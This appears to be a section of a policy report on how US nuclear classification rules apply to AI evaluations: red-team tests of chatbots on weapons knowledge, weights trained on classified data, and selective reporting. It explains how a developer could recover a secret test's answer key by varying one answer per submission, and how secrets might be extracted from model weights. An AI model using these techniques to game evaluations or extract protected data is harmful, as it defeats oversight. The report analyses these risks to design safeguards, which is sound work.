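### How long the review takes

The federal rules set a deadline for classification review only when no guide appears to cover the subject. The question then goes to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the director has 90 days from receiving the paper to decide whether the information should be classified. In the meantime, the laboratory must protect the paper at least as Secret Restricted Data.

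AI papers are more likely than most to need this slower procedure because they can raise questions the guides don't cover. A 90-day wait could make a test of a commercial model out of date, though it would not matter much for a study of plutonium aging.

An author with access to classified information can challenge a classification decision, and the rules forbid retaliation. The agency has 60 days to give a first response. An author who is dissatisfied with the response, or still has none after 180 days, can appeal to the Director of Classification.

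### The duty to publish

The department also has a legal duty to share the science it funds. The Atomic Energy Act provides for both spreading unclassified results and controlling Restricted Data. The August 2026 order on scientific information requires laboratories to make results available to the public "immediately", subject to security, privacy and other laws.

The order defines "immediately" as "as soon as practicable following publication", so the duty to share begins only after the author has published. The order also excludes drafts and preliminary results. A team whose guardrail failed could therefore record the failure in its notes without sharing it, unless the terms of its funding required a final report.

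The department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) runs its public archive. When a laboratory submits a paper, OSTI expects a releasing official at the laboratory to confirm that all the reviews are complete. The August order also lets OSTI collect openly available papers directly from publishers. This saves work, but these papers are already public, so it is too late for OSTI to stop the release of a secret that the laboratory missed.

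The order covers data and software as well as papers. Each research project needs a plan for sharing its data so that others can check the results. If the team can't share the data, the plan should explain how others could check the results without it. For a secret AI test, the plan might name a second laboratory with cleared staff who could repeat the test. The order's definitions of data and software do not mention a model's weights, so it is unclear whether a team that publishes a paper about a model also has to share the model.

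The August orders take effect through each laboratory's operating contract. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, added the new security order to its contract on August 18, 13 days after the order was approved.

The duty to withhold information takes priority over the duty to publish it. But federal rules forbid officials from classifying information as Restricted Data to hide an error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they seriously doubt that new information needs classification, they may not classify it. NNSA could not lawfully classify a bad test result merely because it embarrassed an AI developer, although a contract with the developer might still keep the result private.

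Reviewers have good reason to be cautious, because nobody can undo the release of a weapon secret, while few people will ever learn that a harmless paper was withheld. The department's classification order protects officials from penalties for a wrong decision if it was within their authority and based on a reasonable reading of the guidance. That should reduce the pressure to withhold, but the consequences of the two mistakes still differ.

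### Harmless facts that become secret together

The rules describe two ways that combining facts can produce classified information. In "association", a few facts combine into one classified statement. In "compilation", a large collection of similar facts becomes classified because its selection, arrangement or completeness adds value. The plutonium paper could have either problem. Two of its answers might together reveal a design choice, or 400 correct answers might amount to a handbook.

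Classification by compilation makes it especially awkward to publish part of a document. Reviewers often mark the classified paragraphs, and the author can cut them. The rules forbid such marks on a document classified by compilation, because no single paragraph makes it classified. The author could instead publish 40 of the 400 questions if a reviewer agreed that the smaller set was harmless. Readers could then judge the style of the test but not verify the overall score.

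Publishing a model poses a larger problem for reviewers than publishing a paper, because the model can combine information in new ways for every user. A reviewer can read 400 answers but not every answer the model might give. The Genesis Mission's plan to digitize eight decades of nuclear research makes this a practical concern. Even if every report were individually fit for release, a model trained on all of them might give answers that aren't in any single report. Reviewers would have to judge what the model can infer, which requires red teaming as well as reading.

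### Secrets nobody gave the model

A model trained only on public text could produce correct, secret information about weapons, either by combining published clues or by guessing well. If this happens in a laboratory test, staff have to protect the output like any other unreviewed document until someone with authority determines its classification. This applies even though the training data contained no secrets, because the definition of Restricted Data depends on the information and not on where it came from.

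A private company's position is less clear. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. But new information is presumed to be Restricted Data if it fits the definition, so a chatbot's correct weapon design could be presumptively secret before any official classified it. The department would also have to announce its decision in the Federal Register. The announcement could omit the details, but if it appeared soon after a model's release, it might still lead people to look for what the model had revealed.

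If a user posts a chatbot's answer about bomb design online, the "no comment" policy prevents cleared scientists from saying whether it is right. This protects the secret, but if a university group mistook nonsense for accurate bomb designs and published the claim, the scientists best able to refute it could not publicly correct the group.

As AI models improve, some secrets may become harder to justify. Officials deciding whether to classify new information must consider whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would look absurd. A fact that every good chatbot can work out starts to fit that description. But officials must also consider whether publishing the information would help terrorists or hostile states, and a leak does not automatically declassify anything. They could reasonably keep such a fact secret to avoid confirming the chatbots' answers.

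### What the guidance on generative AI covers

The Department of Energy's published policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns staff that a model may produce controlled information and tells them to treat this as they would any other spill of such data. Anyone unsure whether information is classified must ask a derivative classifier or another classification expert before entering it. Staff must also consider their prompts together, since several harmless prompts might be sensitive in combination.

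The new policy is more permissive than the department's earlier advice. It encourages staff to use generative AI tools and makes them responsible for checking the results. According to FedScoop, a previous reference guide strongly discouraged employees from using generative AI to produce confidential or mission-critical information.

However, the policy does not apply to basic or applied research or to AI used within national security systems. These exemptions cover most of the laboratories' AI safety research and the models used in weapons work. Researchers in these areas have to rely on the general rules, which do not mention language models. More specific guidance may exist in classification guides that the department does not publish.

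### Weights trained on classified data

Neither the department's policy nor the government-wide notice explains whether a model's weights become classified when a laboratory trains it on secret data. The general rules suggest that they often would, because classified matter includes anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and repeat them when prompted, so the weights can reveal a secret even though nobody can read it directly from the numbers. A surrogate trained on a weapons code is a clearer case, since its purpose is to reproduce the code's results.

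A laboratory could try to show that the weights are safe to release by attacking the model and failing to extract secrets. This would be weak evidence, because a better attack might succeed later. The laboratory also could not wait until the weights were old enough to release, because Restricted Data never becomes public automatically with age.

Engineers can limit the problem by keeping classified information out of the original model's weights. They can leave the model unchanged and let it look up classified documents when it answers a question. They can also store the effects of classified training in an adapter, a small separate file that works only with the original model. The original model could remain unclassified, but the adapter and the combined system would need protection.

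Using a model on secret material does not change its weights unless the system also learns from its users. The Information Security Oversight Office distinguishes "closed" systems, which stay fixed after deployment, from "open" ones, which may adapt to what people enter. It describes closed systems as giving the same output for the same input. That description fits language models poorly, because many choose their words partly at random even when their weights are fixed. Whether a secret might have entered the weights depends on whether they changed.

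### How marks reveal answers

The plutonium paper would reveal the right answer to a question whenever it marked the model's answer as correct. Deleting the model's answers would help little if the questions and marks stayed in, because a reader could ask the same public model the same questions and would often get the same answers.

Total scores can also reveal answers if a developer receives enough of them. Suppose a secret test has 100 true-or-false questions and a developer submits two sets of answers that differ only on question 37. If the score rises from 71 to 72, the second answer to question 37 is right. By changing one answer at a time, the developer could work out the whole key with 101 submissions, one as a baseline and one for each question.

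A single score usually reveals much less than the full answer key. The key to 100 true-or-false questions contains up to 100 bits of information, one for each question. On average, a score from 0 to 100 can reveal at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, because it has 101 possible values, and a rating on a five-point scale can reveal at most about 2.3 bits. But a particular score can reveal much more than the average, since a perfect score would confirm every answer.

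Testers can reduce these leaks by keeping the questions secret, reporting broad ratings instead of exact scores, and limiting how many results each developer receives. Even a broad rating could be sensitive if it revealed that a public model was very good at weapon design, because adversaries would then know which model to use. Testers might therefore have to wait to release such a rating until the developer had added safeguards.

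### Publication, summary and silence

Full publication lets outsiders find and fix faults. Readers of Oak Ridge's article on Lantern can notice the slip in its minivan example, and another team can measure the success rates it leaves out.

The nuclear content classifier for Claude relied on risk indicators that NNSA could share, and Anthropic published a summary of the work. Outsiders could work out from the published percentages that the test was too small to show that false alarms would be rare. However, they could not check whether the prompts were realistic, and Anthropic decided which figures to release.

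Other projects have published no results, for different reasons. NNSA's findings from red teaming Claude probably include classified information, and Oak Ridge restricted its vulnerability study as controlled unclassified information. Nuclear secrecy probably does not explain why OpenAI and Los Alamos have not published results from their biology evaluation. They may have worried about biological misuse, had commercial reasons, or never finished the work. Briefly stating the reason for not publishing would help outsiders tell a necessary secret from an abandoned project, and would rarely reveal anything dangerous.

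### Whether secrecy weakens safety research

Critics of secrecy point out that secret results get less checking, because other teams can't repeat the experiment and specialists without clearances can't look for mistakes in the analysis. Much of the expertise in testing AI is in companies and universities, where few people have a Q clearance. A secret test may therefore have excellent physicists to grade the answers but few people who would notice that the AI experiment was badly designed.

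Secrecy also makes it easier to publish only favorable results, which can make those results almost uninformative. Suppose a safe model passes a given test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. If testers run one test and must publish the result, a safe model is three times as likely as a dangerous one to have a pass reported. If they instead run five independent tests and announce only that the model passed one, a dangerous model has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least one, and a safe model almost certainly will. The announcement is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so the public learns very little from it.

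No public evidence shows that NNSA or any developer has selected nuclear results in this way, but outsiders can't rule it out because they don't know how many tests NNSA and the developers ran.

Defenders of secrecy reply that the nuclear tests could not happen without it, because the graders need Restricted Data. A developer may also be more willing to supply an unreleased model if its weaknesses will stay private. On this view, a result that few people can check is better than an open study that can't answer the question.

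Secret work can also have internal checks. Los Alamos and Livermore both employ weapons designers, so each could grade a model's answers without seeing the other's grades. OSTI keeps protected reports as well as public ones, and its secure search tools should help cleared researchers find earlier work. These checks are useful, but both laboratories answer to NNSA, and their staff may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

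The case for secrecy is persuasive for test questions about weapons, their answers and detailed grades. It is much weaker for the number of tests, how they were chosen and how often graders disagreed. Readers would need this information to detect selective reporting, and most of it reveals nothing about how a weapon works. The case is weaker still for AI security research on ordinary systems, where outside experts could check the work and the usual reason for secrecy is a flaw that can be fixed.

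### Ways to publish more

The simplest improvement would be to write classified reports with publication in mind. Federal rules already recommend putting Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when it is important to inform the public. A report on how a chatbot handles nuclear questions could describe the method, the number of experts and the overall finding in its main text, and put the questions and answers in the addendum. A classifier would still have to review the main text, but it should be easier to clear than a report with classified details throughout.

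Testers could also announce their plans before they start. If NNSA publicly committed to running five tests on a model and reporting how many the model passed, that would prevent the selective reporting in the earlier example. If the number of passes was too sensitive to publish, NNSA could give the full record to the congressional committees that oversee it.

A panel of outside reviewers with security clearances could examine NNSA's AI tests, including material the public cannot see, and publish most of its findings, as the National Academies did when they reviewed the laboratories' method for judging weapon reliability. The main difficulty is finding members, because the department is not allowed to clear people just to have them available. It would have to commission a specific review and then wait for the clearances, unless it chose people who already had them.

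Proxy tasks replace a dangerous subject with a harmless one that needs similar skills, as in the Los Alamos biology evaluation. However, success on the proxy may not predict success on the real task. Cleared staff could check this by testing the same models on both tasks and publishing only how well the two rankings of the models agreed. With six models, the chance that two unrelated rankings would match exactly is 1 in 720, so a close match would be fairly good evidence. The staff would have to repeat the comparison periodically, because developers can train their models on a public proxy without changing how well they perform the secret task.

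Delayed release works best for flaws that somebody can fix. Security researchers commonly give a software company a few months to repair a weakness before they describe it publicly. Oak Ridge could treat its restricted vulnerability study the same way if the owners of the affected systems have repaired them. A delay alone does not allow the release of Restricted Data, which stays classified until an official decides to declassify it.

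Anyone can ask for such a decision. A researcher could propose declassifying a broad rating of each model that NNSA has tested, and officials would have to consider its value for public discussion as well as the danger of releasing it. The rules set no deadline for a decision. People can also request particular documents under freedom of information law, and the department has to identify the classified parts so that it can consider releasing the rest. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) also requires the department to first check for Restricted Data in any document that contains other national security secrets. A request could fail if the report belonged to a contractor or contained a developer's trade secrets, so the surest way to secure publication is to agree on it before the test, while the parties are negotiating the terms.
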